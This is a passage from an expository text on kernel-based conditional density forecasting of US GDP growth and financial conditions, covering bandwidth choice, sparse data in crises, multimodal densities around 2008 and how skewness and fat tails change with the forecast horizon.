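The forecaster replaces both parts with kernel estimates. In the data, $x_t$ is the predictor in one quarter and $y_t$ the outcome a quarter later. Each pair gets a two-dimensional bump, the product of a kernel in $x$ and a kernel in $y$. Writing $K_h(u)$ for $K(u/h)/h$, the estimate is

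$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{\frac1n\sum_t K_{h_x}(x-x_t)\,K_{h_y}(y-y_t)}{\frac1n\sum_t K_{h_x}(x-x_t)}=\sum_t w_t(x)\,K_{h_y}(y-y_t),$$

$$w_t(x)=\frac{K_{h_x}(x-x_t)}{\sum_s K_{h_x}(x-x_s)}.$$

The weighted kernel estimator described earlier can make the density depend on the state of the economy by giving more weight to past quarters in which economic conditions were more like today's. *Nonparametric Conditional Density Estimation* (Hansen, 2004) traces the method to a 1969 paper by Rosenblatt.

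An invented example with five past quarters shows how the density's shape can change. The predictor is the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI), which rises when credit is tight. Both kernels are Gaussian, with a bandwidth of 0.5 for the NFCI and 1 point for growth.

| NFCI | Growth one quarter later | Weight if the NFCI is −0.5 today | Weight if it is 1.5 today |
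|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 3.0% | 36% | 0% |
| −0.4 | 2.4% | 43% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 21% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 2.0% | 0% | 49% |
| 1.8 | −3.0% | 0% | 49% |

With easy credit, the density has a single peak between 2% and 3%, and the chance of a contraction is 0.5%. With tight credit, the chance of a contraction is 50% and the density has two peaks, at 2% and −3%, though each comes from a single quarter. The mean is then about −0.5%, where the density is less than a tenth as high as at either peak, so a point forecast equal to the mean would be one of the less likely outcomes.

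Smoothing also weakens the link between predictor and outcome. A draw from the joint kernel estimate is a past pair with independent noise added to both values, so the forecaster in effect conditions on a predictor measured with error. Suppose that growth and the predictor are jointly Gaussian with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.4. The true conditional density has mean $0.4x$ and standard deviation 0.92. With both bandwidths at 0.5, the estimated density would have mean $0.32x$ and standard deviation 1.06, even with an unlimited sample. It would be wider than the unconditional distribution of growth, despite using more information.

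### Growth and credit conditions together

The main macroeconomic application is *Multimodality in Macro-Financial Dynamics* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019), which estimates the joint density of next quarter's US real GDP growth and NFCI, given the current values of both. *Vulnerable Growth*, by the same authors, had already used quantile regression to show that the lower tail of growth moves with financial conditions.

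Adrian and colleagues use data from the first quarter of 1973, when the NFCI begins, to the first quarter of 2019, or 185 quarters. The index combines 105 measures of activity in money, debt and equity markets and in the traditional and shadow banking systems. It is weekly, so they average it within each quarter.

Let $g$ be growth and $z$ the NFCI, with $g_0$ and $z_0$ their values today. With Gaussian kernels, whose standard density is $\phi$, the estimator is

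$$\hat p(g,z\mid g_0,z_0)=\sum_t w_t\,\frac{1}{h_g h_z}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{g-g_t}{h_g}\right)\phi\!\left(\frac{z-z_t}{h_z}\right),$$

$$w_t=\frac{\phi\!\left(\frac{g_0-g_{t-1}}{h_g}\right)\phi\!\left(\frac{z_0-z_{t-1}}{h_z}\right)}{\sum_s\phi\!\left(\frac{g_0-g_{s-1}}{h_g}\right)\phi\!\left(\frac{z_0-z_{s-1}}{h_z}\right)}.$$

Because the kernels are multiplied together, a past quarter gets much weight only if it resembles today in both growth and credit conditions. A quarter that matches on growth but differs by three bandwidths on the NFCI gets about 1% of the weight of a perfect match. Growth and the NFCI are independent within each bump, but the sum of the bumps can show a strong relationship between them, just as round dots on a scatter plot can form a sloping pattern.

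A forecaster can also condition on a chosen value of next quarter's NFCI by multiplying each $w_t$ by the kernel for that value and rescaling the weights to sum to one. The result is the density of growth in that scenario. Adrian and colleagues use such one-variable densities in a Gibbs sampler, which draws the variables one at a time, each conditional on the others. The sampler makes the method practical for larger systems and lets the forecaster fill in missing observations.

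### One bandwidth constant or several

Adrian and colleagues reduce the choice of four bandwidths, one for each of two outcomes and two predictors, to the choice of a single constant $c$. They set each bandwidth to $c$ times the standard deviation of its variable, which puts growth rates and index points on a common scale, and pick the $c$ with the best out-of-sample log score. The best value is near 0.5 for forecasts both one quarter and one year ahead.

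A rule of thumb gives almost the same answer. For $M$ predictors and $N$ outcomes, a version of Silverman's rule in a textbook by Li and Racine sets the bandwidth of variable $j$ to

$$h_j=1.06\,\sigma_j\,T^{-1/(4+M+N)}.$$

Here $M=N=2$ and $T=185$, so the constant is $1.06\times185^{-1/8}=0.55$. For a single series of the same length, the simple rule gives 0.37. The rule minimises the approximate error for a joint Gaussian density, so it is not designed for conditional densities or densities with several peaks. Choosing the constant by log score also favours wide bandwidths, as likelihood cross-validation did for the eight forecast errors. With $c=0.5$, the density retains only 72% of the skewness and 64% of the excess kurtosis of the weighted outcomes, if their standard deviation equals that of the full sample.

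Cross-validation can give each variable its own bandwidth. Hansen describes the least-squares version, which minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i\int\hat f_{-i}(y\mid x_i)^2\,dy-\frac2n\sum_i\hat f_{-i}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\hat f_{-i}$ again leaves out observation $i$. Apart from a constant, this estimates the integrated squared error of the conditional density, averaged over the states that occur in the data.

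Separate bandwidths let the procedure drop a predictor. When $h_x$ is very large, every past quarter has nearly the same kernel height in that direction, so the predictor has almost no effect on the weights. Hall, Racine and Li, in *Cross-validation and the estimation of conditional probability densities* (2004), showed that in large samples, predictors that carry no information about the outcome automatically get large bandwidths, while relevant ones get bandwidths of the usual size. A single constant $c$ rules this out, so the estimator of Adrian and colleagues would still discount quarters in which growth had been different, even if current growth had no bearing on next quarter's distribution.

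In a short sample, though, a huge bandwidth may only mean that there are too few data to show a relationship. Hansen estimated the density of US quarterly growth given the previous quarter's growth, using only data from 1983 to 2004 because growth had become less volatile in the early 1980s. He compared the ordinary estimator with a two-step one, which first estimates the conditional mean with a kernel regression and then the conditional density of the residuals. Cross-validation gave a bandwidth for the predictor of 0.20 percentage points in the ordinary estimator and 592 in the second step of the two-step estimator, so the centre of the two-step density moved with last quarter's growth but its shape did not change.

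Hansen did not find this surprising in such a small sample. The period also excludes the recessions of the 1970s and the crisis of 2008, and he did not use a measure of credit conditions. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the shape of the growth distribution is constant, and fewer than 90 quarters may be too few to estimate how the shape varies.

The two-step method also preserves more of the link described above, since the second step needs to smooth only what the mean has not explained. In Hansen's simulations with 100 observations and the best possible bandwidths, it cut the integrated squared error by up to about half when the predictor moved the mean strongly. With bandwidths chosen from the data, it cut the error by 30% in the same case, but it was somewhat worse when the predictor hardly moved the mean.

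Separate bandwidths still cannot handle every kind of redundancy. If growth depends on how much the NFCI has changed since last quarter but not on its level, two lags of the index are relevant, but only their difference matters. The ideal kernel would be narrow in the direction of the difference and very wide in the direction of the sum, but a product of separate kernels cannot have this shape. Moriyama (2026), in *On large bandwidth matrix values kernel smoothed estimators for multi-index models*, proves that a full bandwidth matrix, which lets the kernel tilt, makes the speed of convergence depend on the number of combinations that matter, not the number of predictors. However, a full matrix has more numbers to choose, three instead of two for two predictors and ten instead of four for four predictors.

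### How many quarters resemble a crisis?

The effective sample size, used above for discounted data, now depends on the current state:

$$n_{\text{eff}}(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_t w_t^2}=\frac{\left[\sum_t K_b(x-x_t)\right]^2}{\sum_t K_b(x-x_t)^2}\approx T\,\frac{\left(E\,K_b(x-X)\right)^2}{E\,K_b(x-X)^2}.$$

Take one predictor $X$ that follows a standard Gaussian, and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $b$. Averaging the kernel over $X$ adds the two variances, so $E\,K_b(x-X)$ is the height at $x$ of a Gaussian with variance $1+b^2$. The square of the kernel is $1/(2b\sqrt\pi)$ times a Gaussian density with variance $b^2/2$, so its average is $1/(2b\sqrt\pi)$ times the height at $x$ of a Gaussian with variance $1+b^2/2$. Substituting both gives

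$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}(x)}{T}\approx\frac{b\sqrt{2+b^2}}{1+b^2}\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{x^2}{(1+b^2)(2+b^2)}\right].$$

At $b=0.5$ this factor is $0.6\,e^{-x^2/2.81}$. The factors for independent predictors multiply, so two predictors at their averages leave $0.6^2\times185$, or 67 quarters. Moving one predictor two standard deviations from its average multiplies that number by 0.24, which leaves 16 quarters, and moving both leaves 4.

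| Bandwidth (standard deviations) | Both predictors average | One predictor at 2 | Both predictors at 2 | Average predictor value in the quarters used when today's is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21 | 3 | about 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 16 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 139 | 71 | 37 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 178 | 155 | 136 | 0.4 |

The forecaster cannot simply widen the bandwidth, because the density would then describe milder conditions than intended, as the last column shows. Mild stress is more common than severe stress, so most of the quarters near a severe state are milder than it. The kernel-weighted average of past values is $x/(1+b^2)$. A density meant for credit conditions two standard deviations tighter than average therefore describes conditions 1.6 standard deviations tighter at a bandwidth of 0.5, and only one standard deviation tighter at a bandwidth of 1.

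Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021), in *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, make a related criticism of the ratio estimator, that its accuracy depends on the distribution of the predictors as well as on the conditional density. They instead divide each past quarter's bump by the estimated density of the predictors in that quarter, so rare quarters count for more. This removes the pull towards milder states but leaves less usable data. Even if the forecaster knew the predictors' density exactly, the 16 quarters in the table would fall to about 8.

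If the true chance of contraction is 40%, an estimate from 67 effective quarters would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The standard error would be 12 points with 16 effective quarters and 24 points with 4. These figures treat the quarters as independent, but tight credit usually lasts for several quarters, so 16 effective quarters may come from only three or four episodes.

Small effective samples can also create peaks. Two Gaussian bumps of equal height form two peaks if their centres are more than two bandwidths apart, and at $c=0.5$ two bandwidths equal one standard deviation of growth. Two independent draws from a single Gaussian are at least that far apart 48% of the time. When two quarters have nearly all the weight, as in the five-quarter example, the estimated density is therefore about as likely to have two peaks as one, even if the true density has only one.

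Growth and the NFCI are in fact negatively correlated, so the amount of relevant data depends on the kind of stress. If the correlation were −0.5, a state with weak growth and tight credit, both two standard deviations from average, would have about 9 effective quarters instead of 4. A state with strong growth and equally tight credit would have about 1. The data provide the least information about combinations that rarely occur, such as a credit squeeze during a boom.

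Adding predictors makes the shortage worse. At a bandwidth of 0.5 and the average state, one independent predictor leaves 111 effective quarters, two leave 67 and four leave 24. If each of the four is only one standard deviation from its average, 6 are left. The rule of thumb would widen the bandwidth to 0.63 for four predictors and two outcomes, which raises the 24 to 44 and the 6 to 13, but does so by giving more weight to dissimilar quarters.

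Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, the best achievable error for a density with smoothness $s$ falls only at the rate

$$n^{-s/(2s+d)},$$

where $d$ counts the outcomes and the predictors together. With $s=2$, roughly two well-behaved derivatives, halving the squared error takes 4 times as many observations for the four dimensions in the growth and NFCI estimate, compared with 2.4 times for a single series. With a second lag of each variable it takes 5.7 times as many. Four times 185 quarters is 185 years. In the words of Racine (2008), in *Nonparametric Econometrics*, kernel methods are "best suited to situations involving large data sets" with a manageable number of variables. Quarterly macroeconomics can meet only the second condition.

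Conditioning is harder still when the current state has no precedent. Suppose today is six bandwidths from the most similar quarter on record and seven from the next. A Gaussian kernel gives the nearest quarter over 600 times the weight of the other, so the forecast becomes a single bump centred on the outcome that followed that quarter. This narrow density understates the uncertainty when the forecaster knows least.

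### Extra peaks when credit is tight

Adrian and colleagues found that the one-quarter-ahead joint density of growth and the NFCI is close to Gaussian in normal times, with a single peak that moves over time and rough symmetry around that peak. When credit is tighter than usual, the density stretches out and develops more peaks. This happened while the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker was bringing down inflation in the early 1980s, around the 1987 stock market crash and the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, and from late 2007.

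The clearest example is the forecast made in the third quarter of 2008 for the fourth quarter, which had two peaks. One combined growth close to zero with an NFCI near its historical average. The other combined a contraction with much tighter credit and had more of the probability. In the forecasts made over the next two quarters, the peak with higher growth almost disappeared. It returned in the forecast made in the second quarter of 2009, and by the third quarter the density again had a single peak, at good outcomes.

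The state of credit affected the number of peaks more than the state of growth did. When growth was in its worst 5% of quarters but credit was not especially tight, the density was non-Gaussian but had one peak. When growth and credit were both in their worst 5%, the one-quarter-ahead density again had a single peak, now at the bad outcome. A second peak, reflecting the chance of a recovery, appeared only at longer horizons. A kernel model of growth alone did not produce the extra peaks, so they depend on including the NFCI.

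The estimated density for late 2008 partly reflects the outcome it is meant to predict. Adrian and colleagues estimated it from the full sample, which includes the fourth quarter of 2008. That quarter gets the largest weight because the state that preceded it exactly matches the forecaster's state. For the Gaussian predictors in the table, a quarter's own outcome would have about 3% of the weight in an average state, 12% with one predictor two standard deviations from its mean and 40% with both. The out-of-sample densities, which exclude later data, also had several peaks during the crisis, but milder ones.

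The pattern also appears with other indicators. In an early version presented in May 2019, Adrian and colleagues replaced GDP growth with the Chicago Fed National Activity Index, a summary of 85 monthly indicators, and found two peaks when financial conditions were tight. The later paper reports similar results with that index, and also with the European Central Bank's Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress in place of the NFCI. The journal version, *Multimodality in Macrofinancial Dynamics* (2021), also concludes that sharp tightenings of credit bring extra peaks.

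*Generative Regression with IQ-BART* (2025) uses a different method, a Bayesian model that estimates the quantiles of the outcome from regression trees and needs no bandwidth for the forecast. Its forecast densities for the next quarter's NFCI in 2008 also have several peaks. The study measures these peaks by the smallest bandwidth at which a kernel estimate of the model's forecast has only one. That bandwidth was large when financial conditions were poor, and slightly larger when growth was low. The agreement between the methods makes it less likely that the peaks come from the kernel or from $c=0.5$. But all these checks use the same few episodes of tight US credit, so they cannot show whether a longer history would contain the same peaks.

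A kernel estimate can have two peaks only if similar conditions have led to two kinds of outcome in the past. Adrian and colleagues point to the 1970s, when tightening credit was sometimes followed by even tighter credit and a sharp downturn, and sometimes by easier credit and a mild downturn. A forecaster whose data included only the mild episodes would have estimated a single peak, at a mild downturn.

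## What happens to skewness and fat tails at longer horizons?

The two-peaked density of late 2008 was a forecast for the next quarter. Policymakers also need densities for longer horizons, because changes in interest rates and budgets take a year or more to affect the economy. If quarterly growth rates are independent, their sum gets closer to Gaussian as the number of quarters increases. But if volatility persists, or average growth falls in volatile times, the density can become less Gaussian as the horizon lengthens.

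### The pull towards the Gaussian

In the simplest case, growth each quarter is a constant plus an independent shock with variance $\sigma^2$, skewness $\gamma$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa$. Growth over $k$ quarters then contains the sum of $k$ shocks. The cumulants of independent variables add up, so the sum has variance $k\sigma^2$, third cumulant $k\gamma\sigma^3$ and fourth cumulant $k\kappa\sigma^4$. Dividing by the matching powers of the variance gives

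$$\text{skewness}=\frac{k\gamma\sigma^3}{(k\sigma^2)^{3/2}}=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt k},\qquad \text{excess kurtosis}=\frac{k\kappa\sigma^4}{(k\sigma^2)^2}=\frac{\kappa}{k}.$$

Growth over four quarters therefore has half the skewness and a quarter of the excess kurtosis of growth over one quarter. *Arbitrage-Free Implied Volatility Surface Reconstruction via Additive Martingales* (2026) proves the skewness result for asset returns and shows that the standardised sum approaches a Gaussian.

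*Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026) uses Gaussian shocks to simplify its simulations of oil prices several periods ahead, partly because accumulated shocks approach a Gaussian distribution and partly because the random terms in the full model can make simulated paths explode.

The shortcut is harder to justify for growth in a single distant quarter. In the autoregression from the start, where $\rho$ is the share of today's deviation from average growth that carries over to the next quarter, growth $k$ quarters ahead is

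$$y_{t+k}-\mu=\rho^k(y_t-\mu)+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\rho^j\varepsilon_{t+k-j}.$$

The forecaster already knows $y_t$, so the first term only moves the centre of the density. Multiplying a shock by $\rho^j$ multiplies its third cumulant by $\rho^{3j}$ and its variance by $\rho^{2j}$. Summing both series gives

$$\text{skewness}_k=\gamma\,\frac{(1-\rho^{3k})/(1-\rho^3)}{\left[(1-\rho^{2k})/(1-\rho^2)\right]^{3/2}}.$$

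With $\rho=0.5$ and shock skewness of −1, the skewness four quarters ahead is $-1.143/1.328^{3/2}$, or about −0.75. Excess kurtosis is calculated the same way, with fourth powers in the numerator and the squared variance in the denominator.

When growth is summed over $k$ quarters, an early shock counts more than a late one because it affects more of the quarters. *Density forecast transformations* (Mogliani and Odendahl, 2024) derives the variance of this sum for Gaussian shocks. A shock with $j$ quarters left to act, including its own, has a weight of $(1-\rho^j)/(1-\rho)$. The skewness and excess kurtosis of the sum depend on the same weights, raised to the third and fourth powers. The table assumes $\rho=0.5$ and shocks with skewness of −1 and excess kurtosis of 2.

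| Quarters ahead | Skewness, that quarter alone | Excess kurtosis, that quarter alone | Skewness, summed growth | Excess kurtosis, summed growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −0.80 | 1.36 | −0.75 | 1.15 |
| 4 | −0.75 | 1.21 | −0.53 | 0.58 |
| 8 | −0.74 | 1.20 | −0.37 | 0.27 |

As the horizon lengthens, the predictive density approaches a Gaussian only for growth summed over the horizon. The density for growth in a single quarter converges to the long-run distribution of quarterly growth, which is still skewed because the latest shock always has the largest weight. "Growth two years ahead" can mean either quantity, so a forecaster has to specify which one before choosing the shape of the density.

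### Volatility that lasts

The formulas above assume that shocks are independent, but volatile quarters tend to come together. Suppose a quarter's shock is Gaussian with variance 1 with probability 0.9 and variance 9 with probability 0.1. Its kurtosis is

$$3\,\frac{E(\sigma^4)}{[E(\sigma^2)]^2}=3\times\frac{9}{1.8^2}=8.3.$$

This is another form of the earlier formula for random variances. *Does the leverage effect affect the return distribution?* (2019) derives it for stock returns over very short horizons.

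If the first quarter's variance lasts all year, the four-quarter sum is Gaussian with variance 4 or 36. Both variances have risen by the same factor, so the kurtosis is still 8.3. If each quarter's variance is instead a fresh draw, the four shocks are independent, excess kurtosis falls from 5.3 to 1.3, and kurtosis is 4.3. For cases in between, let the correlation between the variances of two quarters be $\varphi^j$ when they are $j$ quarters apart. Then

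$$\text{excess kurtosis}=\frac{5.33}{k^2}\left[k+2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(k-j)\varphi^j\right].$$

With $\varphi=0.8$, kurtosis is 7.1 over four quarters, 6.2 over eight and still 4.9 over twenty. The sum approaches a Gaussian, but so slowly that its tails are still fat at the horizons central banks use.

Stock prices provide far more data on this than GDP does. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that the kurtosis of monthly S&P 500 returns is no lower than that of daily returns. A comparison with the same returns in shuffled order suggests that volatility clustering is the cause. *Tail Risk Premia for Long-Term Equity Investors* (2016) also finds that excess kurtosis falls much more slowly with the horizon than it would if returns were independent. In 2002–2007 and 2008–2013, skewness was positive for daily returns but strongly negative for weekly and monthly ones. In 1996–2001,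 it was negative for daily returns and positive for monthly ones, so neither the size nor the sign of long-horizon skewness can be reliably inferred from short-horizon data.

Uncertainty about a model's parameters also persists at longer horizons. Estimating a constant variance from 100 quarters adds a small excess kurtosis of 0.06, which does not shrink as growth accumulates because the same unknown variance applies in every quarter. Uncertainty about $\rho$ can also add skewness. Suppose growth is 4 points below average today and $\rho$ is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Four quarters later, growth is expected to be 0.03, 0.25 or 0.96 points below average, depending on $\rho$. These forecasts are skewed toward low growth, even though the values of $\rho$ are evenly spaced, because they depend on the fourth power of $\rho$.

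### How symmetric shocks produce a skewed year

Alexander, Lazar and Stanescu (2018), in *Analytic Moments for GARCH Processes*, worked out skewness and kurtosis by horizon for a model of asset returns in which bad news raises the next period's volatility more than good news does. When the shocks are symmetric, the return in any single future period is symmetric, but the total return over several periods can be skewed.

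A two-quarter example shows why. Let the first quarter's shock $\varepsilon_1$ be Gaussian with variance 1, and let the second quarter's variance $\sigma_2^2$ be 1 after a positive shock and 3 after a negative one. Each quarter's shock is symmetric around zero, but their sum is negatively skewed because the higher variance after a bad first quarter sometimes makes the total much worse. The third moment of the sum is $3E(\varepsilon_1\sigma_2^2)=-2.39$ and its variance is 3, so its skewness is −0.46. Alexander and her co-authors also show that uncertainty about future variance puts more weight in the tails from the second period on, even if the shocks are Gaussian.

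In macroeconomic data, average growth also tends to fall when volatility rises. *Macroeconomic and Financial Risks* (Caldara, Scotti and Zhong, 2021) uses a vector autoregression in which the mean and volatility move together, which makes the distributions of future outcomes asymmetric. *Capturing Macro‐Economic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2024) finds that downside risks to growth can vary more than upside risks even when every one-step-ahead density is symmetric. For example, if the mean of a Gaussian density falls from 2% to 0% while its standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the 5% quantile drops by 3.6 points and the 95% quantile by only 0.4.

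At longer horizons the forecaster does not know which state the economy will be in, so the density averages over the possible states and becomes skewed. As an example with the two variances above, suppose average growth is 2 points lower in volatile quarters. A calm quarter has a 2% chance of leading to a volatile one, and a volatile quarter has an 18% chance of leading to a calm one. The forecaster knows the next quarter will be calm.

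| Quarters ahead | Chance that the quarter is volatile | Skewness of that quarter's growth | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2% | −0.8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 5% | −1.3 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 8% | −1.5 | 10.1 |

The density for the next quarter is exactly Gaussian, and later densities become steadily less Gaussian. Growth summed over the first four quarters has skewness of −1.0 and kurtosis of 7.6. A lack of skewness in one-quarter forecasts made in calm times therefore does not imply a symmetric density for the year.

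Some evidence suggests that modelling these links improves long-horizon forecasts. In *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), letting volatility and skewness affect the level of the variables lowered the CRPS for US inflation, measured by the GNP deflator, by 6–14% at horizons of six to eight periods. A log score that emphasises the tails improved by at most 0.8%.

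### Estimating the long horizon directly

A forecaster can estimate a kernel density for a longer horizon in two ways. The first, direct estimation, pairs each past state with the outcome $k$ quarters later and applies the conditional estimator to these pairs. It requires no model of the quarters in between.

The 185 quarters from 1973 to early 2019 contain only about 46 separate years and 23 separate two-year periods. A forecaster can get 182 annual growth outcomes by starting a year in every quarter, but neighbouring outcomes then share three of their four quarters. If quarterly growth is independent, these overlapping outcomes give an estimate of average annual growth only about as precise as one from the 46 separate years. They give somewhat more information about the tails. If growth is also Gaussian, their estimate of the frequency of the worst 5% of years is about as precise as one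 from 76 independent years. But one very bad quarter appears in four of the annual outcomes, so in a kernel density it can look like four separate pieces of evidence for a slump.

Direct densities for separate quarters also cannot simply be added up, because they don't describe how the quarters are related. With $\rho=0.5$ and shocks of variance 1, the standard deviation of growth summed over four quarters is 3.1, but a forecaster who treated the four densities as independent would get 2.2. Mogliani and Odendahl estimate the dependence between quarters from how the PITs at different horizons moved together in past forecasts. They then draw four Gaussian numbers with this dependence, turn each into a probability, and take the matching quantile of that quarter's density. The four quantiles form one simulated path for growth.

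They applied this to the US growth densities from *Vulnerable Growth*, in which the PITs of adjacent quarters had a rank correlation of 50–60%. For annual-average growth in 2002–2015, allowing for the correlation improved forecasts of the 10% quantile by about 25%, but the CRPS by only 2.5%. They considered 14 annual forecasts too few for formal tests. For US inflation, where they had 37 years, the CRPS improved by 9% and a version that emphasises the tails improved by 21%, both significant at the 1% level.

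### Iterating a one-quarter density

The other way is to estimate only the one-quarter density and apply it repeatedly. This uses all 185 quarters without overlap, and each simulated quarter automatically depends on the ones before it. It assumes that the chosen predictors, such as current growth and the NFCI, contain all the relevant information about the future. If slumps also depend on something that builds up slowly, such as household debt, the simulated paths will leave out its effect at every step.

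The forecaster has to iterate the whole density, not just its mean. Politis and Wu (2023), in *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, note that feeding one point forecast into the next gives the best prediction only if the relationship is linear. Otherwise, the average outcome across possible states differs from the outcome at the average state. They draw a random shock at each step instead. They also note that the direct method has the drawback of ignoring the observations between the forecast date and the outcome.

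Iteration compounds the errors in the one-quarter estimate. If $\hat m(x)$ is the estimated mean of the next value given $x$, the two-step forecast contains $\hat m(\hat m(x))$, so an error in the first step also makes the second step start from the wrong value. Smoothing errors compound in the same way. Suppose an index of credit conditions is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and has a correlation of 0.8 with its value a quarter later. With a bandwidth $h$, even an unlimited sample would give a kernel estimate of $0.8/(1+h^2)$, rather than 0.8, for the share of the index's value that carries over each quarter.

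| Method | Expected index after four quarters | Standard deviation of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| True density | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Direct kernel, $h=0.5$ | 0.66 | 1.06 |
| Iterated kernel, $h=0.5$ | 0.34 | 1.10 |
| Iterated kernel, $h=0.25$ | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The iterated estimate pulls the forecast towards the average four times, compared with once for the direct estimate, so credit stress fades much too quickly in the simulated paths. The extra variance is less of a problem, because the variance of the paths cannot exceed $1+h^2$. Halving the bandwidth removes most of the error in the mean, but in a real sample each estimate would then use fewer quarters.

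Politis and Wu found that a narrower bandwidth helps in finite samples too. They simulated a nonlinear series and built intervals meant to contain about 95% of outcomes. Five steps ahead, the standard bandwidth gave coverage of 88.7% with 50 observations, 90.9% with 100 and 92.5% with 200. Halving the bandwidth raised these figures to 90.7%, 92.7% and 93.7%. Coverage came within about a percentage point of the target when they also took shocks from leave-one-out errors and allowed for estimation error by re-estimating the model on simulated data. They warn that kernel estimates are unreliable where data are sparse, and large errors there can spoil a multi-step simulation.

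Direct forecasts can also fail after a crisis. *Bayesian Dynamic Factor Models for High-Dimensional Matrix-Valued Time Series* (2024) compares a direct forecast of US growth over the following year with iterated forecasts from a related model. In early 2010 the direct forecast jumped to about 5%, far ahead of the slow recovery, which the iterated forecasts tracked better. This is only weak evidence for iterating in general, because it comes from one episode and the two forecasts use different models.

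### Simulating paths for growth and credit

Adrian and colleagues chose the iterated route for their joint density of growth and the NFCI. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. For each variable, set up a grid that runs from slightly below the lowest observed value to slightly above the highest. The margin starts at 0.1 standard deviations, and the grid points are a twentieth of a standard deviation apart.
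2. Calculate the kernel's cumulative distribution on the grid and check that the density integrates to one. If the grid cuts off too much probability, widen the margin by 5% and check again.
3. Start a path at today's growth and NFCI. Weight the past quarters by their similarity to today, and draw next quarter's growth and NFCI together from the resulting density.
4. Treat the drawn values as the current state, weight the past quarters again, and draw the following quarter. Continue to the last horizon.
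5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many paths. The values in the fourth quarter of all the paths give the four-quarter-ahead density, and adding up growth along each path gives the density of cumulated growth.

Each draw from a kernel density is a past outcome plus a little noise, so a simulated path is a new sequence of quarters much like those on record. No single quarter can be much worse than the worst one in the data, but a path can contain a longer run of bad quarters than any on record. Drawing more paths reduces the simulation noise but not the error in the one-quarter density.

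The Gibbs sampler described earlier gave almost identical log scores and PITs for these two variables.

### Extra peaks from one quarter to eight

How far ahead the unusual shapes lasted after a tightening of credit depended on how severe and widespread it was.

| Episode | How far ahead the density stayed clearly non-Gaussian |
|---|---|
| Volcker disinflation, early 1980s | Four quarters |
| Stock market crash, 1987 | Less than two quarters, roughly |
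| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | Less than two quarters, roughly |
| Financial crisis, 2007–09 | Three quarters, with traces at four |

The forecast made in the third quarter of 2008 still had two clear peaks two quarters ahead. At three and four quarters the peaks merged, and the main peak was now at the better outcome. Forecasts made as late as the second quarter of 2009 still showed possible extra peaks four quarters ahead.

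Adrian and colleagues also started the simulation from chosen combinations of growth and credit. When credit was in its tightest 5%, the density could have extra peaks even two years ahead, including when current growth was in its best 5%. When growth was in its worst 5% but credit was normal, the density's non-Gaussian shape disappeared beyond two quarters. When both were in their worst 5%, the second peak appeared from two quarters ahead.

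The distribution of cumulated growth can have two peaks for several quarters after that of quarterly growth has returned to one. Suppose next quarter's growth is centred on either 0.5% or −2%, with equal probability, and every later quarter's growth is centred on 0.5%. Each quarter also has an independent Gaussian shock with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. From the second quarter on, quarterly growth is Gaussian. But growth summed over a year is centred on either 2% or −0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1 point around each centre. The centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart, which is enough for two peaks. Over eight quarters the standard deviation rises to 1.4 points, and the peaks merge. Similarly, in simulations by Adrian and colleagues, small departures from the Gaussian in quarterly growth built up into large ones in cumulated growth. For a government planning its debt, the level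 of GDP after two years matters more than growth in the eighth quarter.

They then changed the one-quarter density for the end of 2008 and traced the effects over later quarters. When they moved probability away from very tight credit, the extra peaks disappeared two quarters ahead. When they moved probability away from very low growth, the extra peaks remained, and by three quarters ahead the densities were nearly the same as without the change. This suggests that, in this model, credit conditions make the risk of a slump persist. A policy that eased credit might not have had the same effect, because the simulation relies on correlations in past data.

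At long enough horizons, the density always returned to a single peak at good outcomes. Adrian and colleagues suggest that forceful US policy explains this, and that the economy may have settled at the bad peak during the Great Depression. But their data start in 1973 and contain no depression. A simulation that recombines past quarters will return to normal if the economy did so after every slump in the sample. Their bandwidth of half a standard deviation may also make the return too fast, as in the credit index example.

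### The kernel model against two linear ones

To test the forecasts out of sample, Adrian and colleagues first estimated the model on data up to the third quarter of 1982, then added one quarter at a time. They compared it with two linear vector autoregressions, both of the form

$$\mathbf y_{t+1}=A\,\mathbf y_t+\boldsymbol\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\mathbf y$ contains growth and the NFCI, measured as deviations from their means. One had Gaussian errors, and the other took the distribution of its errors from a kernel estimate.

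In good times, the kernel model had the best log scores at one, two, four and eight quarters ahead, and the linear model with kernel-estimated errors beat the one with Gaussian errors. During the financial crisis, the kernel model's one-quarter-ahead scores were worse than those of both linear models. Adrian and colleagues explain that outliers strongly influence a linear model's fit, so the linear models already allowed for large errors before the crisis, while the kernel model gave such a rare event little probability. The thin outer tail of a Gaussian kernel would lower the kernel model's scores further.

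At longer horizons, the kernel model scored better even in the crisis. One likely reason is that credit had already tightened by late 2007 and early 2008, when a forecaster would have made these predictions. The kernel model could give more weight to earlier slumps, whereas a linear model could only shift the centre of its forecast distribution. However, Adrian and colleagues plot the scores over time without formally testing the differences. Choosing the bandwidth by its out-of-sample log score also favours the kernel model, though probably not by much, because the rule of thumb gives nearly the same bandwidth.

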